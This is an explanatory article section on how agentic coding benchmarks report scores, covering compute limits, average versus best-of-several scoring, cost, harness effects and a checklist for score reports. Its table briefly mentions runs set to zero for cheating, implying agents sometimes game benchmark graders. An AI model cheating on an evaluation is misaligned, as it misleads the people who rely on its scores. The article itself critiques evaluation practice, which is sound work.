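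Hardware limits can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team first ran the tasks with plenty of spare time, memory and processing power, then chose limits that didn't affect the results. This approach makes sense when the limits are only there for convenience. If speed is part of the job, designers should test several limits and publish all the scores.

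### Average scores and best-of-several scores

A benchmark that runs each agent several times can report the agent's average result or its best one. Suppose agent A always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B has a 50% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both average 50%. With five attempts per task, A still solves 50% of the tasks at least once, but B solves about 97%. If a task counts only when the agent solves it all five times, A scores 50% and B about 3%.

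For pass/fail tasks, *pass@k* is the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, and *pass^k* is the share solved in all k. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran one coding task 52 times for each pairing of agent and model, and follows earlier advice to report both metrics.

The leaders on ExpertCrowd-SWE differ in a similar way. Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks and in all five runs on 9. Astra earned it at least once on 36 tasks and in all five runs on 15. Counting only each model's best run per task would widen Opus 5.5's lead from 3.6 points to 9.5. On OWE-Bench, Opus 5.5 is 2.6 points behind Astra on average, but their best-of-eight scores are level at about 58%, compared with 68.3% for Fable 5.2.

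The average score is the better guide for someone who will run the agent once. A best-of-several score is useful when the user can run the agent several times and has a reliable way to choose between the attempts, such as measuring how fast each program runs. Otherwise, the user may not get a result that good, because the benchmark picks the best attempt with its hidden grader. Best-of-eight and best-of-five scores aren't comparable, since an extra attempt can raise the best score but never lower it.

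Running more attempts on a fixed budget also makes each attempt shorter. On five OWE-Bench tasks, Cole and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 and Sol either one full-length run or two half-length runs, and submitted whichever half-length run did better on the visible cases. The full-length run scored 5.7 points more on average than the chosen half-length run. A single half-length run scored 9.7 points less than a full-length one, and choosing between two recovered only 4.0 of those points.

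### What a run costs

At list prices, one OWE-Bench attempt costs $105 with Fable 5.2, $235 with Astra and $52 with Sol, not counting hardware. Astra costs more than four times as much as Sol and scores only 3 points higher. Fable 5.2's best-of-eight score requires eight attempts per task, which cost about $840.

Token counts are a poor substitute for prices. Fable 5.2 uses more than twice as many tokens as Astra but costs less than half as much. Comparing models at equal token use instead of equal cost can also change which one leads. At equal token use, Astra scores highest at every level its runs reach. At equal cost, Sol scores highest between about $0.33 and $50 per attempt, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash leads below that. Fable 5.2's first place depends on setting no limit on tokens or cost within the time limit.

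A report should include both tokens and dollars so that buyers can recalculate the cost when prices change. Researchers studying what models can do may reasonably ignore cost.

### Shared or provider-specific harnesses

An agent's score depends on its harness, the software around the model, as well as on the model itself. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. According to *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), scores for the same model on the SWE-bench leaderboard typically span 15.6 points across harnesses. Repeat submissions of the same model and harness typically span 5.4 points, so the harness doesn't account for all of the larger range.

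A *shared harness* gives every model the same tools and instructions, so a difference in scores is less likely to come from one company's better software. DeepSWE, the set of original programming tasks, gives every model a single command-line tool for this reason. A *provider-specific harness* tests each model with the tools its company trained it to use, which are also the tools customers will use. With a shared harness, a model may score lower because the tools are unfamiliar.

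ExpertCrowd-SWE runs all the models on one platform with the same tasks and step limit, but gives each model the kind of tools its provider trained it to use. Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that some of the score gaps may therefore reflect the tools, and they plan to repeat the test with a single shared tool.

Even that test can't fully isolate the models, because any one harness may suit some models better than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this matters on 22 benchmarks. Its *reliability* score, from 0 to 1, is the share of variation in the results that reflects the differences people want to measure. On the nine benchmarks analysed separately, reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking complete systems (a particular model in a particular harness), but 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the underlying models.

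Adding tasks can't fix this. Let M be the variance of lasting differences between models, H the variance that arises because models suit different harnesses, and a the number of harnesses tested. With an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking is

M / (M + H / a).

If M and H are equal, reliability can be at most 0.5 with one harness and 0.75 with three. In Hardy and colleagues' data, adding unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.10. Most of the benchmarks in that data had only two or three harnesses, so the estimates for individual benchmarks are very uncertain.

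Large differences between models are more likely than small ones to survive a change of harness. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) finds that a new harness roughly preserves the ranking even when it changes the scores, and argues that a harness can rarely lift a weak model above a much stronger one on a hard benchmark. Harness effects therefore matter most when models have similar scores, and these comparisons get the most attention on leaderboards.

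A benchmark that ranks products should use each provider's own harness and name the whole system in the results. One that ranks models should test them in several harnesses, including a shared one. If it can use only one, it should at least not present the ranking as independent of the harness.

### What a score report has to state

Companies often combine results from different tests when they announce a model. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares several such announcements from September 2026. Anthropic reported a score of 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. A gap that large probably means the benchmark version, harness, budget or scoring differed.

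Rules for excluding runs can matter just as much. Vrdoljak and colleagues discarded and repeated runs that hit the step limit or output limit, including 27 by Opus 5.5 and none by Astra. If those 27 had counted as zeros, Opus 5.5's score would have fallen from 67.3% to about 64%, level with Astra's. Many would probably have earned partial credit, so the real effect is likely smaller. Readers can work this out only because the team published the number of discarded runs. OWE-Bench instead grades the agent's work as it stands when time runs out.

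A comparable report needs at least seven items, shown here for Fable 5.2 on OWE-Bench:

| Item | What to state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task version | Which tasks and graders, and their date | 26 tasks, November 2026 leaderboard |
| Harness | Name, version, tools and web access | Modified Proximus harness, web snapshot of 1 October 2026 |
| Budget | Limits on time, steps, tokens and hardware, and how much the agent used | 4 to 18 hours per task, 86% used on average |
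| Number of runs | Runs per task, and whether the score is an average or a best | Average of eight |
| Interval | The range, and which kinds of noise it covers | 46.2% to 63.0%, including task sampling |
| Cost | Tokens and price per run, and what the price leaves out | 211 million tokens and $105, without hardware |
| Excluded runs | How many runs the team dropped, repeated or set to zero, and why | None set to zero for cheating |

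Benchmark reports should also include every model's score on every task, with private tasks identified only by number. Anyone can then calculate a paired comparison between two models, even if the original report never compared them, which isn't possible from each model's interval alone.
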